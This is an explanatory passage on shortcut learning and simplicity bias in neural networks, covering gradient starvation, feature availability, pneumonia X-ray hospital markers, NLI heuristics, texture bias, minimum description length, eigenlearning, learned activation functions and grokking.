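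Many spurious features come from ordinary facts about the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will classify most photographs of cows correctly. But it will miss a cow on a beach, and it may report a flock of sheep on an empty hillside. Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze until researchers found they were smelling the paint.

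### How one feature crowds out another

A network that has learned an easy feature may fail to learn a harder one because of how the training error changes once it has learned the first. The presence of an easy feature is not enough to explain the failure, since photographs of cows on grass show the cows as well as the grass, and a large network has enough weights to detect both.

Classifiers usually train on *cross-entropy*, a measure of error that depends on the probability the network gives to the right label. With two labels, let m be the network's score in favour of the right one, so that its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The error on one example, and the factor by which that example's contribution to every weight change is multiplied, are

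$$\text{error} = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-m}\big), \qquad \text{factor} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

At a score of 0, the network gives the right label a probability of 50 percent, and the factor that scales the weight updates is 0.5. At a score of 5, the probability is 99.3 percent and the factor is about 0.007. An example that the network already classifies with confidence therefore hardly changes any weights, including those that could detect another feature.

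Suppose a model scores a photograph for "cow" by adding two numbers, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. The first number is 1 if there is grass and −1 if not. The second is 0.1 if there is a cow's outline and −0.1 if not. In the training photographs, the two numbers always have the same sign. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its number, so the grass weight grows ten times as fast. When the score reaches 5, the weights are about 4.95 and 0.5, and the outline contributes only 0.05 to the score. Training then almost stops. Without the grass feature, the outline's weight would have to reach 50 for the same score. For a cow on a beach, the score is −4.95 + 0.05 = −4.9, so the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.7 percent.

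*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the term a more general definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature and z₂* the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

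meaning that a stronger first feature leaves the network with a weaker response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks trained on cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples.

They also showed that a small change in the data can trigger it. They trained a network with 500 ReLU units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different architecture did not change this.

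Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so nothing in training pushes it to learn chess. In their view, the harm comes from failing to learn chess, not from learning the arrows. They add that starvation, the neglect of weaker features, is useful when the strongest feature still predicts the label in new cases, because it protects the network from overfitting.

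One test of shortcut learning asks a network to sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score 75 percent. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80 or 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. After standard training, the network scored 91.1 percent on the training images and 23.7 percent on the test images. When trained on grey images instead, it scored 73.0 percent on the test.

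The network may have relied on colour because colour is easier to extract than the shape of a digit, or because colour was the more reliable guide during training. Colour was right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the digit. An ideal statistician with the same data would also have followed the colour whenever the two disagreed. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary how reliable a feature is independently of how easy it is to extract.

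### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial data to study two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is the probability that the feature alone gives the right label. Its *availability* covers whatever makes a network use the feature more than its predictivity justifies.

Each of their examples had a core feature, which was right 90 percent of the time, and a potential shortcut, which was right no more often than that. They spread both features over 100 input numbers and multiplied the shortcut's part by a constant, which made the shortcut more available without adding any information.

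Some reliance on a less predictive feature can be justified, because it may add information to the better one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They tested both on 900 combinations of the two features and measured how closely the answers followed each feature:

$$\text{reliance} = \text{agreement with shortcut} - \text{agreement with core},$$
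$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. In one example, the shortcut bias was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

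A linear model can cancel a difference in scale between features by giving the larger one a smaller weight, and it learns how much smaller from examples in which the features point to different labels. The photographs of cows on grass in the example above included no such cases, so even a linear model gave little weight to the cow's outline.

For very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for which of two features has more influence. If a is a feature's scale and μ is the distance between a class's average and the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

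$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

An accuracy of 90 percent corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85 percent to μ = 1.04. Under this rule, the less predictive feature dominates once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not how much accuracy a real network would lose.

In images, one source of availability is size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger object even when the smaller one was more predictive. This may explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does. In photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Removing the background's colour, or parts of the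 background, made the network classify the birds more accurately.

### One simple feature against many complex ones

A feature can also be available because it is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because one class has high values and the other low. In a "five-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

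In one dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 more complex "five-slab" features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled some of them across the test examples so that they no longer matched the labels. When they shuffled the linear feature, the network did no better than guessing. Shuffling the other 49 had no effect on its answers and almost none on its confidence. The results were the same with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the complex ones and classified the data perfectly.

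Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had no digits to use. In the coloured-digit test, by contrast, the network neglected the digit. Whether a feature is simple enough to dominate therefore depends on which other features are present.

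In these experiments, ignoring the complex features caused no errors on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted the label only 95 percent of the time, while each of the other features, which had seven slabs, still predicted it perfectly. Networks of six different sizes scored between 94 and 95 percent on the test data, and about 50 percent when the researchers scrambled the noisy feature. An extensive search for better training settings did not help. The networks' training accuracy was at least 98 percent, so they must have memorised many of the noisy examples instead of using a feature that classified them correctly. This goes beyond a shortcut as defined above, because the networks did worse than they could have even without a distribution shift.

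All these features are artificial or partly artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used such data because no one had a general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with a single hidden layer and confirm the preference for simple features in those networks. Real photographs rarely contain one perfectly clean simple feature, so complete neglect of all other features is probably an extreme case. The more gradual effects that Hermann and colleagues measured are likely more typical.

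### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays still work at hospitals they weren't trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from different sets of hospitals, then tested them on X-rays from both the same hospitals and outside ones.

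Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that appeared in the scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, the network could predict it reasonably well by recognising the hospital, without much information about the lungs.

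Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 300 of A's but only 10 of B's come from patients with pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores patients only by hospital gives everyone from A the same high risk score and everyone from B the same low one. If we pick one ill and one healthy patient at random, the ill patient has the higher score in 57 percent of cases, the healthy one in 1 percent, and they tie in 42 percent. If a coin toss breaks ties, the rule ranks the ill patient first 78 percent of the time. On new X-rays from the same two hospitals, this would look like moderate success. But the rule can't help a doctor at either hospital tell ill patients from healthy ones, because all patients there have the same score.

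The token also fits Hermann and colleagues' account of availability. A bright object that looks the same in every scan from a hospital is probably much easier for a network to extract than signs of pneumonia, which vary from patient to patient.

### Word overlap in language models

Language models can also rely on simple features. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using three rules based on the sentences' words and structure. The examples in the table are new.

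| Rule | The second sentence follows if it... | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | The nurse was called by the pilot. | The nurse called the pilot. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the first | The judge near the singer left. | The singer left. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the train stopped, the passengers complained. | The train stopped. |

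These rules work for many common sentences, so a model that uses them can score well on an ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test set with many sentence pairs for which the rules give the wrong answer. They tested models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. One was BERT, a pretrained transformer that was among the best language models at the time. The models did very poorly, which suggests that they had learned the rules.

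Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar result for a test in which models evaluate arguments. BERT had been pretrained on large amounts of text, but it still relied on a shortcut, doing better than chance by using words such as "not" as cues. Its performance fell to chance when researchers changed the dataset so that such words no longer predicted the answer.

Shortcuts also appear in much larger language models. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues reported that models learn to associate grammatical patterns with particular topics. Nonsense words in the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" could lead a model to answer "France". The researchers found these associations in several open models and in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The effect may also matter little for ordinary questions, in which the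 grammar and the meaning usually point to the same answer.

### Texture and shape in image models

People mainly use shape to recognise solid objects. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image networks do the same, using pictures in which shape and texture conflict. One picture shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A person sees a cat, but standard networks classified it as an elephant. The researchers concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

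In ordinary photographs, texture is a good guide to what an object is. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which a network recognised many objects from small patches, without information about how the patches fit together. Such a network can fail on unusual cases. Hermann and colleagues suggest that it might misclassify a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than a typical cat's.

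Networks may prefer texture to shape partly because texture is more available, covering the whole object and sometimes the background too. Hermann and colleagues describe an experiment using images with conflicting shapes and textures, in which the texture initially filled the entire picture. As the researchers faded the texture from the background, networks increasingly classified by shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Tom Burgert and colleagues challenged the original conclusion. Forcing a network to choose between conflicting cues in a picture does not show how much it depends on each. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured the loss of accuracy. They found that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, the form of small parts of an object. Newer architectures such as Vision Transformers depended on it less.

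The two studies reach different conclusions about texture, but both suggest that older convolutional networks make little use of an object's overall form. Part of the disagreement may come from how each study distinguishes texture from local shape. The 2018 result is therefore better evidence that these networks rely on local detail than that they rely on texture in particular.

### Which layers are responsible

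Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which layers of an image network cause shortcut errors. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained it separately on two versions of the same data. In one experiment, they added a handwritten digit to the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit was random in the clean version, but matched the correct label in almost every image of the skewed version. On clean test images, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.3 percent when trained on the clean version and 25.3 percent when trained on the skewed version.

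To trace this difference of 21 percentage points, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained hybrid networks, in which some blocks learned from clean data and others from skewed data. They used the hybrids to measure two effects:

- *Encoding* is the share of the extra errors that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones from skewed data.
- *Forgetting* is the share that remains when the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data.

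They moved one block at a time into the early group to calculate how much each block adds. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on the photographs with digits and on a second task, classifying people's hair colour, where gender was the spurious feature.

| Block | Digit: encoding | Digit: forgetting | Gender: encoding | Gender: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% | −0.2% |
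| 2 | 10.5% | 0.9% | −3.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 19.3% | 64.5% | 15.9% |
| 6 (last) | 0.1% | 76.1% | 6.2% | 80.2% |

The shortcut is spread across more than one block, with earlier layers making the spurious feature easy to use and later layers neglecting the robust one. The positions of these layers varied with the feature and the architecture. Gender was encoded in later layers than the digit, probably because a network needs more layers of processing to detect it. Advice about which layers to retrain may therefore not carry over from one network or task to another.

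The last block, a single linear layer, accounted for 67 to 88 percent of forgetting across four architectures and three datasets when the spurious feature was nearly always present. "Forgetting" may be too strong a word. In the digit experiment, keeping the first five blocks from skewed training and training only the last on clean data would remove about 76 percent of the extra errors, so the earlier blocks must still extract much of the information needed to recognise the object, and the last layer does not use it. Pretraining may partly explain this, since these networks had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet before training on the skewed data.

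### Is a shortcut a sound heuristic?

Fabi and Hagendorff defend shortcuts as a machine version of the *one-clever-cue heuristic*, in which an animal bases a decision on a single useful cue. For example, an animal can catch a moving object by keeping it at a steady angle in its view, without working out the object's path. Similarly, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them is well adapted to photographs of cows on meadows. If it fails to recognise cows on beaches, Fabi and Hagendorff blame the experimenters for not providing a varied enough dataset. They still think it is worth aiming for a deeper understanding than shortcuts provide.

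They are right about data in which the spurious and robust features always agree. Nothing in the pictures of stars and moons favours shape over location. More pictures of the same kind would not help, just as more mail from unknown senders could not correct the initial preference of the spam filter in the first section. The experimenter has to add pictures in which the features disagree, or choose a network with a different bias.

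But networks can also neglect a better feature when the data distinguish it from a worse one. Shah and colleagues' networks used a feature that was right 95 percent of the time even though others were always right, and they lost accuracy even on the kind of data they had trained on. Hermann and colleagues found that nonlinear networks relied too much on the more available feature, while linear models trained on the same data hardly did, so the dataset cannot explain the difference.

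This also weakens the comparison with human heuristics. The take-the-best heuristic starts with the most valid cue, whereas a neural network tends to start with the cue that is easiest to extract. Gradient starvation can then prevent the network from learning a more valid cue.

The pneumonia case is weak support for Fabi and Hagendorff too. They argue that the network's rule suited the hospitals it had trained on, because it did very well on their X-rays. In the invented two-hospital example, however, the marker helped only to compare patients from different hospitals. A doctor must compare patients within one hospital, so a good score on the pooled X-rays would not show that the rule was useful even in the hospitals the network had trained on. X-rays from hospitals with equal rates of pneumonia would have removed the marker's advantage, but experimenters can balance a dataset only for features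 they have noticed.

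## When the preference for simplicity helps and when it harms

A preference for simple functions keeps a network from fitting noise, but it can also lead the network to classify cows by the grass they stand on. The amount of training data partly determines which effect is stronger, because the network will favour a complicated rule over a simple one only if the complicated rule predicts better on many examples.

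### Counting the cost of a rule in bits

Imagine two people have the same photographs of birds, but only one knows the labels, "water bird" or "land bird". She wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. She can list them, or send a rule that predicts the labels from the photographs, along with corrections for its mistakes. A longer rule is worth sending if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best rule is the one that takes the fewest bits in total, including its corrections.

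Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that trained neural networks behave roughly as this principle recommends. For a rule p and N training examples, the total to minimise is

$$L(p) + N \cdot c(p).$$

L(p) is the rule's *description length*, the number of bits needed to state it. c(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the best possible predictions. L(p) is fixed, while the total number of extra bits grows in proportion to the number of examples.

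Three rules for classifying the bird photographs, with invented figures, illustrate the consequences. The spurious rule uses only the background, water or land. The robust rule uses the bird's body. The third rule also identifies the nature reserve from the plants in the photograph and uses what it has learned about backgrounds there. It makes the best possible predictions for the reserves in the training data but may fail at a new one.

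| Rule | Description length (bits) | Excess cost per example (bits) | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 | Total for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 100 | 0.3 | **400** | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | **3,000** | 21,000 |
| With reserve cues | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** |

Setting the totals equal gives the dataset sizes at which the cheapest rule changes:

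$$100 + 0.3N = 1{,}000 + 0.1N \;\Rightarrow\; N = 4{,}500,$$
$$1{,}000 + 0.1N = 10{,}000 \;\Rightarrow\; N = 90{,}000.$$

A preference for simplicity favours the robust rule only between 4,500 and 90,000 examples, a range that Marty and colleagues call a "robustness window". With fewer examples, it favours the background rule, which harms generalisation to new reserves. Within the window, it protects the network from relying on the plants. Adding data therefore helps at first but does harm beyond 90,000 examples.

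Both limits depend on the features available. More varied photographs would make the background a worse guide, and if that raised the spurious rule's excess to 0.5 bits per example, the lower limit would fall to 2,250 examples. If instead each reserve stamped its logo on its photographs, so that the third rule took only 1,400 bits to state, that rule would need fewer total bits than the spurious rule after about 4,300 examples. This would happen before the robust rule needed fewer bits than either, so there would be no window. If the spurious and robust rules agree on every training example, as they did for the stars and moons in the previous section, their excesses are equal and no amount of data makes the robust rule's total smaller than the spurious rule's.

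This is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule with a prior that halves for each extra bit in a rule's description. Apart from a constant, the total is then the negative base-2 logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, so the rule with the shortest total description is the most probable. Marty and colleagues also make the empirical claim that networks trained by gradient descent switch rules at about the dataset sizes where the totals cross.

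### The coloured-digit experiment

To test this claim, Marty and colleagues adapted the coloured-digit test from the previous section, in which a network classifies digits as below 5 or not. They changed the test so that they could control three features. Each image came from one of two artificial environments, corresponding to the nature reserves.

| Feature | Relation to the label | What the researchers varied |
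|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | Gives the label, except where they had flipped it at random | Share of flipped labels |
| Colour, red or green | Matches the label one way in the first environment and the opposite way in the second | Share of images from each environment |
| Watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the right edge | Identifies the environment | Number of patterns to memorise |

One experiment compared a spurious rule based on colour with a robust rule based on digit shape. Three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75 percent of the time. No images had watermarks or flipped labels, so shape always gave the right label. The colour rule therefore needs 0.81 extra bits per image to encode the labels, and the shape rule needs none.

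A second experiment compared the robust rule with one that uses environment cues. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone could not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15 percent of the labels, which limited a network that recognised every digit correctly to 85 percent accuracy, with an excess loss of 0.61 bits per image. A network that could identify the environment could predict every label from the colour, including the flipped ones, but it had to memorise 100 watermarks, 50 for each environment, to do so.

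The researchers estimated description length by *prequential coding*. They trained a network on a few images, used its predictions to encode the labels of the next block of images, trained a new network on all the images so far, and repeated this with larger and larger blocks. Early predictions are poor, so the labels take extra bits to encode. The sum of these extra bits, counted until the predictions stop improving, estimates the final function's description length. For example, if labels need 1 bit each for the first 100 images, 0.5 bits for the next 400 and 0.1 bits after that, the estimate is 100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.4 = 250 bits. By this measure, a function is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. To get an estimate for a single feature, the researchers shuffled all the other features across the images.

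They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes that contained all the features. Like Shah and colleagues, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images to find out which one a network relied on. They recorded a switch at the dataset size where shuffling the second feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first.

Across all settings, the predicted sizes at which networks switched were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. As expected, networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a less reliable guide, and stopped using digit shape sooner when more labels were wrong. They began to use the watermarks later when there were more of them to memorise.

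Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the description lengths and the observed switches both came from the same kind of network. But the description lengths came from training on one feature at a time, while in the main experiment the features were present together. Gradient starvation could therefore have kept the networks relying on colour long after the predicted switch, but apparently it did not.

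The images were partly artificial and only 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks were small and fully connected, since each estimate requires training many networks from scratch. The candidate rules used separate features, so the theory predicted sudden switches, but real networks switched gradually and probably used both features for a while. Ordinary photographs contain many features that each predict the label to some degree, and a network may never rely on just one of them. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of robust rules, which would reduce the data needed to reach the window.

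Shah and colleagues' networks may be an exception to the theory, because they kept using a feature that was right 95 percent of the time even though others were always right. Encoding the labels with that feature takes about 0.29 more bits per example than with the better ones. If the better features took 10,000 more bits to describe, a network should switch to them at about 35,000 examples. No one has estimated the description length of those features, so the networks may have had too little data to switch, or gradient descent may have failed to find the solution with the shorter total description.

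### A fixed total of learnability

The compression account compares a few rules for one task. A result about *kernel regression* covers all target functions together and shows that favouring some of them worsens generalisation on others.

Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the training inputs and a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the *kernel*. The prediction is

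$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^{\top}(K + \theta I)^{-1}y,$$

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, K contains the similarities among the training inputs, y holds their labels, and θ is a ridge penalty as in the second section. The method matters for neural networks because extremely wide ones, trained on squared error, make the same predictions as kernel regression with a kernel that depends on their architecture.

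Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the *learnability* of a function f, scaled so that f(x)² averages 1. They label n training inputs with f, compute the prediction, and average the product of the two over all inputs and training sets:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\hat f(x)\big].$$

A perfect prediction gives a learnability of 1, and a prediction unrelated to f gives 0. Now take a complete set of uncorrelated functions, meaning one from which every other function can be built by adding multiples of its members. Simon and colleagues proved that

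$$\sum_{f} \mathcal{L}(f) = n \;\text{ if } \theta = 0, \qquad \sum_{f} \mathcal{L}(f) < n \;\text{ if } \theta > 0.$$

Each training example thus adds at most one unit of learnability to the total, whichever kernel one chooses.

The spam filter from the first section has eight possible cases, so a complete set contains eight functions. With five training labels and no penalty, their learnabilities sum to 5. If each function takes only the values 1 and −1, reproducing the five training labels contributes 5/8 to each function's learnability, or 5 in all. The predictions for the three unseen cases must therefore contribute zero in total, so a kernel that predicts those cases well for one function has to do worse than guessing for others. Wolpert's theorem gives a similar result by averaging over all 256 labelings, but this result needs only eight functions and so is more informative about any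 one of them.

Every kernel has its own complete set of functions, called *eigenfunctions*, and gives each one an *eigenvalue* λ that measures how strongly it favours that function. Simon and colleagues derived an approximate formula for how the kernel divides the total:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}.$$

With no penalty, κ is the number that makes the learnabilities sum to n. The table applies the formula to an invented kernel for 40 possible inputs. The kernel's 40 eigenfunctions fall into four groups of ten, from smooth functions to ones that vary rapidly.

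| Group | Eigenvalue | Learnability with 20 examples | With 30 examples | With 20 examples, after raising the third eigenvalue to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very smooth | 9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Smooth | 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Rough | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Very rough | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

Raising the third eigenvalue triples the learnability of the rough functions but lowers the total learnability of the other three groups by exactly the amount gained. *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (AIhub, 2021) calls this a zero-sum competition.

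For a function that the kernel disfavours, a few examples can be worse than none. According to Simon and colleagues' formulas, the first examples increase the error if the function's eigenvalue is below

$$\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{2\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

again with no penalty. For the original kernel in the table this is about 3.6, so the error on both rough groups would rise at first. Kernel regression fits the first few labels with smoother functions and then makes confident wrong predictions elsewhere. Mingard's network in the third section also got worse with more data when it tried to learn the parity of seven facts.

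Simon and colleagues used the law to show how hard parity is for any kernel that treats all directions in the input space alike, including those of fully connected networks. With an odd number d of yes/no facts, the parity of all the facts has the lowest learnability among 2ᵈ⁻¹ eigenfunctions. These share a total of at most n, so its learnability cannot exceed n/2ᵈ⁻¹, and for n up to 2ᵈ⁻¹ the expected squared error is at least

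$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right)^2.$$

A learner that always predicts 0 has an error of 1. For 21 facts, reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible cases.

### How far the law applies to trained networks

For kernel regression, the learnabilities sum exactly to the number of training points. Simon and colleagues tested this on a circle of ten points by training wide networks on each of ten eigenfunctions, and the sum was approximately the number of training points. Their formulas also gave accurate predictions for networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, on artificial functions and two-class versions of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the agreement was still good with only 20 units per layer.

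The experiments used small datasets and fully connected networks, and the proof depends on a fixed kernel. Ordinary networks change their internal features during training, which amounts to changing the kernel in response to the labels. They could in principle exceed the total for functions that suit their learned features.

The order in which a network learns functions seems to depend less on the kernel staying fixed. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predicted how the error of kernel regression falls with more examples on several image collections, including ImageNet, using only the correlations among the inputs and a breakdown of the target function into polynomials. Fully connected networks whose features changed during training also learned these polynomials in the order predicted for kernels. This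 supports using the theory to predict which functions a network will learn first, but not to calculate how much it can learn in total.

Training time also affects how much the data can change a preference. In kernel regression too, stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty. While training is short, adding examples hardly changes the error on new cases, because the penalty determines which functions the method can fit. Once training has run long enough to fit the data closely, more training no longer helps but more examples do. Simon and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. A network that stops too early may therefore keep a simple rule even when the dataset is large enough to justify a better one. (Marty and colleagues trained their networks until the error stopped improving.)

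### Learning a preference from data

If every preference harms generalisation on some tasks, a designer might choose a different one for each kind of task. *Neural Redshift*, discussed in the third section, traced much of the preference for simple functions to ReLU units. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with units whose shape they learned from data.

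A unit's *activation function* is the rule that turns its total input into its output. The researchers represented this function by about 50 points spaced between −5 and 5 and joined by straight lines. They could move the points up and down to produce a smooth curve, a wave or a series of sudden jumps.

The method has two loops:

1. The inner loop starts with random weights and trains the network on part of the data. The activation function stays fixed.
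2. The outer loop measures the trained network's error on a different part of the data and moves the points of the activation function slightly to reduce that error. It then starts the inner loop again with new random weights and a new division of the data.

Fresh weights and data keep the activation function from depending on one network or sample, so it can be reused in later training. The outer loop selects for low error on held-back data, not for simplicity or complexity. The researchers measured complexity afterwards by moving in a straight line between training inputs and adding up the changes in the network's output along the way.

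The learned functions hardly improved image classification on four standard datasets. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant that closely resembles GeLU, which many current networks already use. When it started from a flat line, it produced wave-like functions that did about as well. ReLU therefore seems close to the best choice for this kind of task, though not the only good one.

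The same images gave a different result when the network had to output the class as a number, such as 7.0 for a picture of a 7. This *regression* task is harder for a network because a small change in a digit's shape may require the output to jump from 1 to 7. The researchers measured accuracy by rounding the output to the nearest class. Learned functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions, whereas accuracy and complexity were unrelated in the classification version.

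Tabular data often contains sudden changes too. A shop's sales may differ greatly between Saturday and Sunday, although the day column changes by only one. On 16 real datasets, ordinary ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees, which split the data at thresholds in individual columns. Learned activation functions closed this gap. Giving each column its own learned function worked best and sometimes beat the trees, because it let the network make sharp distinctions in one column at a time. The best level of complexity varied from table to table, and on some, ReLU was nearly good enough.

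Teney and colleagues also tried to influence which of two features a network uses. As in Shah and colleagues' experiment, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and a ReLU network used only the digit. One learned function strengthened the reliance on the digit, and another shifted it towards the photograph. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained without informative digits, and with enough training the network again relied mostly on the digit. The outer loop also used validation images in which only the desired feature predicted the label, and a developer could not build such a set without knowing which feature is spurious.

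All these networks were small and simple, so the gains may not carry over to larger designs that already adjust the preference for simplicity in other ways. Complexity also did not fully explain accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU differed in accuracy from equally complex networks with learned activation functions.

### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new cases until many training steps later, when it improves sharply. Researchers mostly observe this in arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo 27, where the answer is the remainder after division by 27, so 20 + 10 gives 3. The right answer repeats in a regular pattern as the inputs grow, which is very different from the slowly varying functions that ReLU networks favour.

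Teney and colleagues suspected that this mismatch causes the delay. For modular addition, the two-loop method produced activation functions shaped like sine waves, whose frequency depended on the modulus. Networks using these functions generalised about ten times sooner, which almost eliminated the long delay. The researchers also learned a single activation function for 22 arithmetic tasks. They scored each network's accuracy or learning speed as a percentage of the best result for that task. The shared function averaged 61.5 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLU.

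These results show that a more suitable preference can remove the delay. They don't explain how a ReLU network eventually generalises despite its preference, or why generalisation is more stable in one design than the other. Some networks with learned functions became less accurate with further training, while ReLU networks that had generalised kept their accuracy.

### Opposite effects within image classification

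Teney and colleagues treated image classification as one kind of task, while Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, looked for differences between image classification tasks. Chang and colleagues worked with CLIP, a family of OpenAI models pretrained on images and their captions. In the convolutional versions, they replaced ReLU with a curve whose smoothness they could adjust with a number β. At β = 1 the curve is ReLU. Lower values make the network less sensitive to fine detail compared with gradual changes across the image, and the researchers interpret this as a stronger preference for simplicity.

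They fine-tuned each version on CIFAR-10, then tested it on CIFAR-10, two newer collections of similar photographs, and *adversarial* images, which contain small changes calculated to cause errors. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50. The attack in the last column, PGD, repeatedly uses the network's gradients to adjust the pixels.

| β | Average on CIFAR-10 and the two newer collections | Accuracy under the PGD attack |
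|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ReLU) | 90.74% | 41.21% |
| 0.9 | 91.04% | 40.68% |
| 0.8 | 91.79% | 28.07% |
| 0.7 | 92.05% | 26.59% |

The setting that was best for ordinary photographs thus made the network much easier to attack. The researchers think this is because separating adversarial images requires a more complicated boundary between classes. Under the same attack, a deeper ResNet was also less accurate than with ReLU at β = 0.8 and 0.7, but slightly more accurate at 0.9. A Vision Transformer became more resistant when the researchers adjusted it towards greater complexity. The pattern does not hold for every attack, since one that rearranges pixels without using gradients gave mixed results.

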